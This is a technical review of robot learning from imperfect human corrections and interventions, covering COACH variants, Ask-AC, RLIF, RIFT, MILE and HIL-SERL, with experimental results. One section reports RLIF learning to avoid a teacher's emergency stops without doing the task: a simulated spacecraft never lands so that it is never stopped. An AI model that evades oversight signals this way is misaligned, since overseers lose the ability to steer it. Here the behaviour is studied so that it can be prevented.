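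In the sequential combination, the teacher corrects the policy until they see nothing left to improve. Policy search then continues without the teacher and repairs the damage done by the teacher's mistakes.

In the simultaneous combination, the teacher's corrections replace the random variation. Each episode begins with the weights the last one ended with, so the teacher can see the advice take effect. Celemin and colleagues avoided random variation between corrected episodes because users who see the robot do the opposite of what they just taught it may conclude that it is ignoring them. After ten episodes, the learner computes the weighted average. If bad advice in the last four episodes raised the cost, those four contribute little to the average, and the policy returns to roughly where it was before them. Random variation resumes only when the teacher stops giving advice.

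Like the task reward in REPaIR, the cost function has to be correct and scores each episode only as a whole, so one bad correction among nine good ones can remain.

### Reversed advice on the cart-pole task

The main test was a version of cart-pole in which the learner had to keep the pole upright and the cart in the centre for up to 5,000 steps. Lower scores were better, and a perfect episode scored −5,000. As the teacher, Celemin and colleagues used a policy they had already trained with policy search. It compared its own action with the learner's and signalled "more" or "less", and a program reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of these signals at random. They ran each method 50 times.

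Corrections alone gave the fastest start but a worse final policy than either combination with policy search, and their performance suffered most as errors increased. The sequential method, in which the teacher stopped giving corrections after 50 episodes, had the most stable learning curve. With 40% of the advice reversed, its policy improved drastically once policy search took over. It then learned much as policy search alone does, but about 300 episodes ahead.

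The simultaneous method started more slowly than corrections alone, because averaging over ten episodes dampens good changes as well as bad ones. It overtook corrections alone after about 30 episodes with perfect advice, 40 with 20% of the advice reversed, and 90 with 40% reversed, and it had the best final performance of any method. However, the simulated teacher's chance of giving advice fell by 5% after every episode, so by episode 90 it was advising about 1% as often as at the start. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method would work with a teacher who keeps making mistakes at the same rate.

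With 0% and 20% reversed advice, the simultaneous method also surpassed the policy that played the teacher, but at 40% it did not. Those two results meet two of the three yardsticks. The learner performed the task better than its teacher, and it must also have been right to depart from the feedback, since the signals on balance favoured the teacher's own action in every state. It used the cost function to find where to depart. Surpassing the teacher is less remarkable than it may sound, because the teacher was itself produced by policy search on the same task, and such a search often stops at a policy that can still be improved.

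### Teaching a task and performing it

Five people then used a keyboard to teach the same cart and a real pendulum. The pendulum's motor was too weak to lift the weight directly, so the policy had to swing it back and forth first. On the cart, every method that used human advice learned about five times faster than policy search alone. On the pendulum, policy search needed seven times as many episodes to match what people achieved with 20 episodes of corrections. In both tasks, the two combinations produced the best policies.

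Celemin and colleagues also asked the participants to operate the machines themselves by remote control. The table compares each group's best attempt after some practice with the result of teaching. Lower scores are better on every task. The inverted wedge is another balancing task, scored by its average tilt.

| Task | Operating by remote control | Teaching with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | −249 | −4,576 |
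| Pendulum, simulated | −82 | −361 |
| Pendulum, real | −68 | −391 |
| Inverted wedge, simulated | 0.228 | 0.070 |
| Inverted wedge, real | 0.272 | 0.084 |

Nobody managed to balance the pendulum by hand, and on the other tasks people kept balance for only a few seconds. Yet they could teach policies that scored over 90% of the maximum on the cart, probably because teaching doesn't require such fast reactions. A person can see that the cart should have pushed harder, but by then it is too late. The policy stores the advice and applies it on time in the next episode.

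These policies performed far better than the teachers did themselves, but they may not have surpassed what the corrections favoured on balance, which nobody measured. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only five participants and a single figure for each task, although the policies did better in all five comparisons. The human teachers' error rate is unknown, so the claim by Celemin and colleagues that their methods tolerate mistaken advice rests mainly on the experiments with a simulated teacher.

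### When the teacher can no longer see the difference

Another experiment comes closer to the third yardstick, the teacher's ability to judge results. A robot arm with three joints had to learn which joint angles would bring its tip to a requested point. People corrected it by eye but judged depth poorly. With corrections alone, the average error was about 12 mm. The two combinations, which also used the measured distance to the target, reduced it to 7 mm. The measurement let the policy keep improving after the teachers could no longer see well enough to guide it.

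Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice*, saw the same limit in a harder task and found a way to shift it. A robot arm had to swing up a ball hanging by a string from a cup and catch it in the cup. Two people, one of them an author of the paper, acted as teachers. When the arm started from a human demonstration, it first caught the ball after about 10 episodes with corrections alone, 15 with corrections plus policy search, and 60 with policy search alone.

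Once the ball landed in the cup, teachers using corrections alone had little reason to continue, and the policy soon stopped improving. Corrections plus policy search kept improving the policy until about episode 70, because a tracking system measured how far the ball fell from the centre of the cup. The researchers then switched to a smaller cup, only 1.3 times as wide as the ball. Scores improved faster, although a smaller cup might be expected to make teaching harder. The ball now hit the rim when it was off centre, so the teachers could see the error and correct it. Corrections alone then did about as well as the combination. With the large cup, the policy had stopped improving because the teachers could not see the remaining error well.

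The same study compared corrections with demonstrations by the same people. Five participants drew letters with a pen to train a simulated robot arm, whose first attempts were imperfect copies of the letters on the screen. Each participant then tried to improve the arm's drawing in two ways. Five more demonstrations reduced the error by about 40%, while correcting the arm during five attempts reduced it by 80%. With a real arm and a new group of participants, the reductions were 31% and 84%. People could again see what was wrong with a movement more accurately than they could make the movement themselves. Part of the gap may be due to the equipment, because the participants don't usually write in front of a camera.

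In a test with simulated arms, correct advice sometimes led to a wrong update. The hand had to pass through a given point at a given moment. Teachers said which way it should move, and a program translated this into changes in the joint angles. With only two joints, the program sometimes produced a very different posture or found no solution, and the update then harmed the policy. The combined method still reduced the cost by 95% within 50 episodes, compared with about 210 for policy search alone. But policy search alone overtook it after 280 episodes and finished with a reduction of 99.2%, against 97.9%. With 50 joints, there were many ways to carry out each correction, and the combined method needed about 25 episodes for a 95% reduction. Policy search alone had not reached that level after 500.

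Celemin and colleagues did not deliberately reverse any signals in the motor-skill study, but they added a constant 0.05 to |H(s)| so that contradictory advice could not halt learning. By the arithmetic above, this raises the expected step at 40% error from 0.04e to 0.05e.

### Replaying old corrections: D-COACH

Corrective COACH uses each correction once. In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) replaced its weighted features with a neural network, which generally needs far more examples than a teacher can supply. Their method, D-COACH (not to be confused with Deep COACH, which learns from approval and disapproval), turns each correction into an example in which the right action was a + h × e, where a is the action the learner took. The network trains on this example immediately and also trains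 repeatedly on stored recent examples.

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, explain that the store replaces H(s) because both let earlier corrections moderate the effect of new ones. They add that a COACH teacher only has to indicate an improvement, whereas a DAgger teacher has to supply the best action.

The store should help with random errors because the network can average over them. Suppose it holds ten corrections of the same action a, two of them reversed. Eight examples recommend a + e and two recommend a − e, so a network that minimises the squared error settles on a + 0.6e. Without the store, each update follows only the latest correction, even if it is wrong. But old examples may correct actions that the learner no longer takes. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues kept only the latest 200 corrections on cart-pole and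 1,000 in a car-racing game.

The test used a simulated teacher, a policy that a person had previously trained with D-COACH. In both games, the learner did better with a store and 20% wrong advice than with perfect advice and no store, so using the feedback well made more difference than getting perfect feedback. Some of the wrong advice in the racing game was partly right, because a correction there covers steering, acceleration and braking, and it counted as wrong if any of the three was wrong.

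Ten people then taught the same games after about five minutes of practice. Their policies did worse than those of a simulated teacher that made no mistakes, and Pérez-Dattari and colleagues attribute the gap partly to human error. An experienced teacher spent about 75 minutes on the racing game and produced a policy that averaged 903 points, just above the 900 that count as solving it. The paper compared this policy with other programs but not with the teacher's own driving, so it does not show whether the policy surpassed the teacher.

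### Larger steps where the learner is uncertain

The worked example above also reveals a weakness of Corrective COACH. H starts at zero, so the first corrections have the least effect, although a beginner needs large changes. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, suspected that this explained its slow start on cart-pole. Their alternative, Gaussian Process Coach, represents both the policy and the teacher's advice with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that report how uncertain each prediction is. The size of a step is

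uncertainty about the policy + uncertainty about the teacher's advice + a small constant.

The first correction in an unfamiliar state therefore has a large effect. If the teacher keeps saying "more", the action moves to values the learner has no advice about yet, so uncertainty stays high and the steps stay large. If the advice alternates, the learner returns to actions it already has advice about, and the steps shrink, as they also do in Corrective COACH.

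Wout and colleagues compared Gaussian Process Coach with Corrective COACH, using a simulated teacher that commented on 5% of the steps and gave wrong advice 0%, 10% or 20% of the time. On a pendulum, Gaussian Process Coach learned faster at first, but the final results were similar. On cart-pole, it did better at every error rate. A variant that scaled its inputs automatically was easier to set up but suffered more from errors. The largest gap was in a spacecraft-landing game, but it had little to do with mistaken feedback. Corrective COACH performed poorly there even with perfect advice, because the game's eight-dimensional state made it impractical to design suitable features by hand.

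When four people replaced the simulated teacher, both methods reached top performance on the pendulum and on cart-pole, and the differences were not statistically significant. Corrective COACH no longer showed the sensitivity to errors it had shown on cart-pole with the simulated teacher. Wout and colleagues explain that people watch what their advice does. If a correction has too little effect, they repeat it until the behaviour changes, and they can presumably undo a slip in the same way. The simulated teacher reversed the same share of signals whatever happened. Tests with simulated teachers may therefore overstate the harm from errors that people notice. A teacher won't correct errors that come from a misconception, however, because they will be satisfied with the result.

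### Asking for advice and ignoring bad answers

Wout and colleagues also found that the learner improved faster if it requested corrections when it was uncertain about the advice for its current action. In *Ask-AC*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement to teach the learner when to ask. Their learner chooses from a fixed list of actions. Before each step it can act by itself or consult an advisor, who names an action that the learner carries out and learns to imitate. The training gradually discourages questions about states in which the learner has already received an answer. It encourages them again in states where the learner's estimate of its future reward proves badly wrong, for example when the environment changes.

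The advisor was a program trained on the same task. Averaged over eight tasks, the learner needed 20% as many steps as an ordinary learner to reach the same score, and it asked 11.5 questions for every 100 answers a constantly supervised learner received. In one of the tasks, another spacecraft-landing game, it averaged 274 points when tested without the advisor. A learner trained without advice, using the same algorithm that produced the advisor, averaged 264. Each average had a spread of 17 to 18 points, so the 10-point difference is no evidence that the learner surpassed its advisor.

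Liu and colleagues then made the advisor return a random action some of the time. The learner did at least as well as one without an advisor as long as more than 40% of the advice was correct. This is consistent with the 50% limit for reversed signals, because random errors are spread across several actions. Suppose there are four possible actions and the advisor gives a random answer 60% of the time. Some random answers are right by chance, so the advisor recommends the right action 55% of the time and each wrong one only 15% of the time. When the only possible advice is "more" or "less", every error points in the opposite direction, so advice that is right 40% of the time points the wrong way on balance.

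Ask-AC has a further protection that Corrective COACH lacks. The learner treats asking for advice as one of its actions, and the task reward determines whether it keeps asking. If the answers do not help, it asks less often and learns from its own experience instead. Liu and colleagues found that even very inaccurate advice did not mislead it. The protection works only if the task reward is correct and errors in the advice affect that reward.

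## Interventions as the only reward: RLIF

When an operator takes over from a robot, the robot can learn from the operator's actions and from the timing of the takeover. HG-DAgger, the variant of DAgger with human takeovers, trains the policy only on the actions, so an operator who steps in at the right moments but steers badly will produce a policy that steers badly. Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback (RLIF; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) learns from the timing instead, and needs neither a task reward nor good actions from the operator.

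When the operator takes over, the learner's last step before the takeover gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0. The learner stores all the steps, including the operator's, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest total reward, which is the one that leads to the fewest interventions. The policy earns no extra reward for copying the operator's actions.

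Luo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Suppose a self-driving car is heading for a parked lorry, and its last chance to change lanes comes four steps before the step that makes the driver brake. A policy that copies the driver learns to approach the lorry at full speed and brake at the last moment. RLIF instead learns from the timing of the braking. It puts a penalty of −1 on the step before the driver brakes and carries it back to earlier choices. If each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by 10%, staying in lane at the last chance to change is worth −0.9⁴ = −0.66, while changing lanes is worth 0. Once the learner has tried changing lanes, it will choose to do so, although the driver never demonstrated it.

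For this to work, interventions have to be more likely after bad actions than after good ones.

### A simulated teacher that judges better than it acts

To test the method with teachers of known quality, Luo and colleagues built a simulated teacher from two separate parts. Its acting policy, π_exp, chooses the actions it takes when it is in control. Its reference value function, Q_ref, estimates how good any action is, and it comes from a different policy, π_ref, which may be much better. The teacher can thus recognise a bad move without being able to make a good one. If the learner's policy is π, the teacher intervenes in state s with probability

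- β, if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,
- 1 − β, otherwise.

The threshold δ sets how much worse than the teacher's own action the learner's action must be before the teacher objects. β is the probability that the teacher follows its own judgement. Luo and colleagues used values of β close to 1, such as 0.95. At 0.95, the teacher fails to step in 5% of the times it should, and steps in 5% of the times it should not. This is random reversal at a rate of 5%, so the discrimination J is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

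In practice they replaced δ with a percentage, and the teacher intervened if the learner's action was worth less than about 97% of its own. If the teacher's action is worth 80, it will usually intervene when the learner's is worth 70 and stay out when it is worth 79.

The tests used three simulated tasks: turning a pen to a target position with a robot hand, and making a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper move forward. For each task, Luo and colleagues trained teachers at three skill levels. A score of 100 matches a reference expert, and for the pen the score is the percentage of successful attempts. As a control, they ran RLIF with a teacher that intervened at random times.

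| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | about 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | about 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
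| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

With value-based timing, the hopper learned to move equally well from a teacher that could hardly move and from an excellent one. HG-DAgger did worse with less skilled teachers, as expected of a method that copies actions. Random timing did much worse than value-based timing with the weakest walker and pen teachers, so the timing of interventions carried information about the task. The hopper results are less clear, because the score of 75 with random timing had a spread of 29.

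RLIF did not score highest in every comparison. HG-DAgger, which copies the teacher, reached 113 when the best walker teacher took over at random 85% of the time. Copying works well when the teacher is excellent and gives many demonstrations.

### How much of the improvement came from the teacher

Luo and colleagues started the learner with 50 runs by an expert policy in its memory for the hopper and the pen, and 10 for the walker. They set the rewards in these runs to zero, but the runs were still examples of skilled movement. Behavioural cloning on this data alone scored 65 on the hopper, 44 on the walker and 54 on the pen. On the hopper, where the teacher scored 15 and the learner 108, some of the gain may therefore come from the starting data rather than the teacher. HG-DAgger began with the same data and ended at 25 on the hopper, so the weak teacher's corrections left it worse off than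 copying the starting data would have.

On the pen task, the score with the weakest teacher was 64, with a spread of 18, while cloning scored 54, with a spread of 14. This difference is weak evidence that the interventions added anything. On the hopper and the walker, the gain over cloning is too large to dismiss as random variation.

The design of the simulated teacher also suggests that the starting data mattered. The teacher compares the learner's action with its own, so a learner that behaved exactly like the weak teacher would trigger only the accidental 5% of interventions. The rewards therefore don't favour a hopper that scores 108 over one that moves as badly as its teacher. Something else must have led to the better policy, probably the expert runs in memory.

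The quality of the teacher's judgement mattered too. Luo and colleagues repeated the walker test with reference value functions trained on data from worse policies. With the teacher that scored about 20, the learner's score fell from 103 with the best value function to 67 with a mediocre one and 34 with a poor one. With the teacher that scored about 110, it fell from 109 to 86 and then 79, the last with a spread of 50. With the best value function, switching from the stronger teacher to the weaker one lowered the learner's score by 6 points, much less than switching to the poor value function did with either teacher. When the weaker teacher was paired with the poor value function, the policy still did better than its teacher but worse than cloning the starting data.

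A learner can therefore surpass its teacher's performance by drawing on the teacher's judgement, as an athlete does with a coach. RLIF cannot correct that judgement, and the policy gets worse when the judgement does. In the simulations, the judgement came from a trained value function, so the timing of the interventions gave the learner information about the task reward even though it never saw the reward itself. The results show what RLIF can do with a teacher who judges about as well as a trained value function, but not whether people judge that well.

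### Inserting a peg and unfolding a cloth

Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF with an experienced human user, who supervised a real robot arm with a 3D mouse. Touching the mouse took control away from the policy, and the step before the touch got the penalty. Two cameras on the arm's wrist filmed the scene. The arm received ten commands a second and had five seconds for each attempt. The learner's memory started with five imperfect runs recorded by hand.

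The first task was to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets and computing time, the policy succeeded in all 20 test attempts. The second task was to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and a reward for this would be hard to program. After seven rounds, the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts.

These results show that a policy can learn a precise task quickly from the timing of a person's interventions. Luo and colleagues don't report the operator's own success rate on the same tasks, so the results don't establish whether the policy surpassed the operator.

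### What the bound guarantees

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. Let V be the total discounted task reward that a policy earns from the start, with V* for the best policy, V_ref for the reference policy and V_exp for the teacher's acting policy. Then

V* − V_RLIF ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ).

γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the lorry example), and ε is how often the learned policy chooses a different action from the teacher or from the reference policy, whichever is more often. The minimum corresponds to the better of the two policies, so RLIF should end up close to the reference policy if the teacher judges better than it acts. For DAgger the corresponding bound is V* − V_exp + δε/(1 − γ), which depends on how well the teacher acts but not on the reference policy.

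The proof assumes that β is constant and above 0.5, so interventions are more frequent after bad actions than after good ones. It also assumes that the learner finds a policy that maximises the intervention reward, and that the teacher would not intervene against its own actions or those of the reference policy.

This last assumption is more demanding than it looks, because the teacher in the proof is stricter than the one in the experiments. It intervenes whenever the learner's action is worse than the reference policy's by more than δ. Suppose that in some state the reference policy's action is worth 10, the learner's 5 and the teacher's 4, and that δ is 1. The teacher in the experiments doesn't intervene, because the learner's action is better than its own. The teacher in the proof does, but by the same rule it would also have to reject its own action. The assumption excludes this case,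 so the theorem covers only teachers whose actions are never worse than the reference policy's by more than δ. A loss of at most δ per step adds up to at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ), which is the most by which RLIF's guarantee can exceed DAgger's. The evidence that RLIF can train a good policy under a very weak teacher is therefore mainly experimental.

### Avoiding the teacher without doing the task

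The simplest kind of intervention is an emergency stop, in which the teacher presses a button to end the run but doesn't demonstrate what to do instead. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, used such stops to speed up learners that also had a task reward. Cutting off unpromising runs greatly reduced the experience needed for learning but made the final policy slightly worse.

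Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied learning when the teacher's stops are the only feedback. In one of their tests, a simulated spacecraft had to land, and the teacher stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, which avoided every stop but meant the spacecraft never landed. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, they objected more generally that in many realistic settings, avoiding interventions is necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

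Their analysis starts from the set of all policies that minimize interventions. This set contains only the best policy if the teacher stops every action that differs from the best one, but nearly every policy if the teacher stops only a single dangerous action in a single situation. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a teacher is by the largest difference in true task reward between any two policies in the set. When that difference is small, the learner earns nearly the same true reward whichever of these policies it picks.

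When the difference is large, the choice depends on a small bonus that RLIF's learning algorithm adds for varied behaviour to encourage exploration. Among policies that avoid interventions equally well, the algorithm therefore settles on the one with the most random actions, whether or not they help with the task.

Pronovost and colleagues propose to choose with the help of an earlier policy, π₀, which has learned something about the task from demonstrations but does not yet perform it well. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, maximises the discounted sum over all steps of

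−φ(s, a) − ω × D(π, π₀),

where φ is the probability that the teacher stops the action, D measures how far the new policy's choices in that state depart from those of π₀ (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), and ω is a small weight. Avoiding stops comes first. Among the policies that manage it, RIFT chooses as if each action earned a reward of log π₀(a|s). If π₀ descends slowly with a probability of 60% and hovers with a probability of 10%, these rewards are −0.5 and −2.3. The teacher objects to neither action, but hovering now costs more.

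The test of RIFT on the spacecraft used a simulated teacher that stopped any action worth much less than the best one. Errors were then added to the stops. The table gives the share of landings that succeeded without a teacher present.

| Errors in the stops | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Teacher misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 0.31 | 0.99 |
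| Teacher misses 99% of them | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Needless stop in 80% of runs | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Needless stop in 99% of runs | 0.59 | 0.61 |

A missed stop weakens the penalty for a bad action but changes nothing else. Even a teacher who misses 99% of bad steps has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of stopping the run at least once if the bad behaviour lasts 100 steps. A needless stop does more damage because it also hides the rest of the run from the learner. RLIF failed when stops came long after the problem began, because the penalty then fell on actions that had little to do with it.

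RLIF succeeded in only about two thirds of the landings even when the teacher made no mistakes, and its results varied without a clear trend when the teacher made needless stops. It struggled on this task mainly because too many policies avoided the stops, a problem that fewer teacher errors would not have solved.

These results are compatible with those of Luo and colleagues. Pronovost and colleagues use the name RLIF for their own algorithm with ω set to zero. It started from the same π₀ as RIFT, but it had no expert runs in memory and no corrective actions from the teacher, either of which could have shown it how to complete the task. It also did well in a version with a less tolerant teacher, which left fewer policies to choose from. People may also leave fewer loopholes than a rule about landing speed, because they tend to step in when progress stalls, as Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues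 (2026) found in *Q-OIL*. Luo and colleagues' simulated teacher instead steps in at single bad actions.

RIFT in turn depends on π₀. Pronovost and colleagues constructed an earlier policy that had learned only from the stops and landed successfully about half the time. RIFT did not improve it, because it contained no information beyond the stops. They also prove that no rule for choosing among policies that avoid interventions is right for every possible task, so the missing information about the task has to come from another source.

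The teacher was an optimal policy, so the learner could not outperform it. In one variation, however, the teacher also stopped descents at speeds that the optimal policy itself used. RIFT then learned to approach the ground more slowly than either the optimal policy or π₀, and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed. It still completed the task, using behavior that nobody had demonstrated. Pronovost and colleagues did not test the method with people.

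### Learning from the steps without an intervention: MILE

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argued in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) that a decision not to intervene is also feedback. If an operator watches a robot for a minute and takes over for ten seconds, they have judged the robot's behaviour in the other fifty seconds too. RLIF uses this information crudely, by giving the steps without an intervention a reward of 0 instead of −1. Korkmaz and Bıyık extract more from it in *MILE* (Model-based Intervention Learning, 2025) by modelling how a person decides whether to step in.

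In their model, the operator cannot see the robot's next action in advance and has to predict it. They step in if the action they would take themselves seems considerably better than what they expect from the robot. For an operator who would take action a in state s, the probability of an intervention is

Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̂(s) − c).

Q̂(s) is the average value of the actions the operator expects from the robot, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84%). Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. An operator is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake.

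The robot does not know Q, but Korkmaz and Bıyık assume a Boltzmann-rational operator, who chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so the learner can work with probabilities alone. It trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for what the operator expects the robot to do. The training objective has two equal parts, predicting at every step whether the operator intervened and predicting the operator's actions when they did.

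The absence of an intervention changes the policy. Suppose, for example, that the robot has two possible actions, the operator expects it to take the second, and c is 1.

| Probability the policy gives the second action | Predicted chance of an intervention |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 14% |

If the operator stays out, the prediction in the first row is bad, and training will raise the policy's probability for the second action. The prediction hardly changes between the second and third rows, so training will raise that probability little further. The operator's inaction is evidence that the robot's action was acceptable, but only weak evidence that it was the best. MILE interprets these steps more cautiously than some earlier methods, which copy the robot's own actions from them as if they were correct, with a reduced weight.

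Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with RLIF, HG-DAgger and three other methods on a spacecraft-landing task and three tasks for a simulated robot arm. After one round of 15 episodes, MILE had or tied for the best result on every task. RLIF was unreliable with so little data, except on a peg-insertion task, where it matched MILE. On a drawer-opening task, MILE without any demonstrations did better than RLIF with five expert demonstrations.

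In a longer test on two of the tasks, MILE matched its teacher's success rate within ten rounds of one episode each and then exceeded it, so the policy surpassed its teacher by the first yardstick. Korkmaz and Bıyık do not explain how. The policy may have kept the robot's own successful behaviours, which the teacher had not interrupted, and learned from the teacher only what it lacked. However, the comparison favoured MILE because the simulated teacher decided when to intervene using the same formula that MILE assumes.

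Tests with people are therefore more informative. On a real arm that had to push an octagonal block through a closely fitting hole, MILE reached a success rate of 80% after four rounds of three attempts each, while the imitation methods hardly improved. Korkmaz and Bıyık left RLIF out of this test because it had done less well in simulation. Ten participants then supervised the same arm and controlled it 30% to 40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network or a rule that always predicted no intervention.

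In this model, the decision to intervene depends only on the current state, whereas a real operator may wait to see whether the robot recovers by itself. The model also assumes that the operator can accurately predict what the robot will do. An operator who trusts the robot too much will intervene too rarely, and the learner will treat its uncorrected mistakes as acceptable.

MILE and RLIF both treat a step without an intervention as evidence in the robot's favour, so inattention affects both in the same way. If an operator always watches the gripper and never the arm's elbow, the error is systematic, and each further round adds more apparent approval of whatever the elbow does.

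## Real operators correcting robots that also have a task reward

RLIF and MILE receive no task reward, so they have to rely on the operator's judgement. A robot that is also rewarded for finishing the task can check the operator's corrections against results. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL. Researchers have compared most later methods with it.

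### Corrections as experience: HIL-SERL

The operator first spends around five minutes steering the arm to record about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier trained on these examples then supplies the task reward from camera images, giving a positive number when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

In HIL-SERL, the robot acts by itself during training, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is heading toward failure. The system keeps two memories. The first starts with the demonstrations and adds the operator's steps, while the second collects every step taken during training, whether by the operator or the robot. Each round of training draws half its examples from each memory. If the operator has control 10% of the time, human actions therefore make up 55% of the training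 examples, because they fill all of the first half and a tenth of the second.

However, HIL-SERL does not train the policy to copy these actions. Each example consists of a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. A network called the critic, which estimates Q(s,a), learns to predict

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the current policy would choose in s′ and γ is the discount factor. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high Q, whether or not they resemble the operator's.

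Suppose the operator rescues a badly placed part and finishes the task in 40 steps. The critic learns from this that success is possible from that position. Later the robot comes across a way to finish in 20 steps. If each step of delay reduces the reward by 3%, the operator's route is worth 0.97⁴⁰ = 0.30 and the shorter one 0.97²⁰ = 0.54, so the policy switches to the shorter one. HG-DAgger only imitates, so nothing in its training would favor the shorter route.

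Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data. The table shows results for five of the twelve tasks and the average.

| Task | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time, imitation | Time, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Fitting the top of a shelf | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
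| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Average | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Training took one to two and a half hours per task, except for the timing belt, which took six. In one task, the robot had to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, a motion too fast for anyone to correct, so it learned from only 30 demonstrations and the task reward. It succeeded every time, compared with 8% for imitation.

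Luo and colleagues call the speeds superhuman, but these figures are relative to imitators, not the operators. An imitator works at roughly its teacher's pace, so a policy 1.8 times as fast is probably faster than the operator too. But an imitator can lose time where the operator did not, so this isn't certain.

### When people take over

HIL-SERL's success rates don't measure the quality of the corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured that quality with eight people who already knew how to steer a robot remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks with HIL-SERL's method. The operators were in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs.

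To assess these steps, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with its value functions V*(s) and Q*(s,a). Because the only reward comes at the end, a higher value means fewer steps remain.

The human operators took over when the robot's progress stalled. In the steps before they intervened, V* had stopped rising or had fallen. Compared with the best available action, the robot's action was about as good when they took over as when they let it continue. RLIF's simulated teacher, by contrast, reacts to single bad actions.

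Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simulated operator that is more likely to step in when the change in V* over the last few steps is below a threshold. The best fit to the human data used nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, on a scale where success is worth 1. Because the threshold is negative, V* has to fall by more than 0.158, not just stay flat, before the simulated operator becomes more likely to step in.

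They then tested three rules on human data that they had not used for fitting.

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were right | Takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the single action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

A robot's progress predicts operator takeovers better than its single actions do, but more than four in five of the predicted takeovers did not happen. Much of what makes a person step in remains unexplained.

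If people react to several steps of lost progress, the step that RLIF penalises may be no worse than the others, and the mistake happened earlier, as with the late stops in the spacecraft test.

### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps to success after it by the number after the best action in the same state. The reference policy scores 1 by definition. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. If the best action would leave 20 steps to go, the average demonstration action would leave about 38 and the average correction about 63.

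In 83% of whole takeovers, the robot approached the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal than it started. The operator's action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

If each correction is taken to mean that the operator's action was better than the robot's, the corrections were wrong 30% to 48% of the time. These errors are probably less harmful than random reversals, which would leave almost no usable signal at the upper end of that range. Many of the errors may involve two actions that were nearly equally good, and a person may briefly move away from the goal to get a better grip.

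The average score may also exaggerate how bad the corrections were. Close to the goal, taking six steps instead of two gives a score of 3. Operators also take over when the robot is in an awkward position, whereas demonstrations start from a convenient one. But even if both effects are large, a method that treats corrections as a second set of demonstrations overestimates the quality of its training data.

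### Better actions or different ones

At the end of training, the robot's policy tended to favor different actions from the corrections it had received. In the states where people had intervened, the actions it favored had reference values at least as high as those of the human actions.

Teegavarapu and colleagues are cautious about interpreting this as a policy surpassing its teachers. Operators and final policies both succeeded in about 70% to 80% of attempts, and the researchers argue that the policy should have succeeded more often if its actions were much better. They think many of the gaps reflect different solutions, such as when a person grasps an object from the left but the policy has learned to grasp it from the right. The operator sees only what the robot is doing at the moment and may not know which approach the policy is learning.

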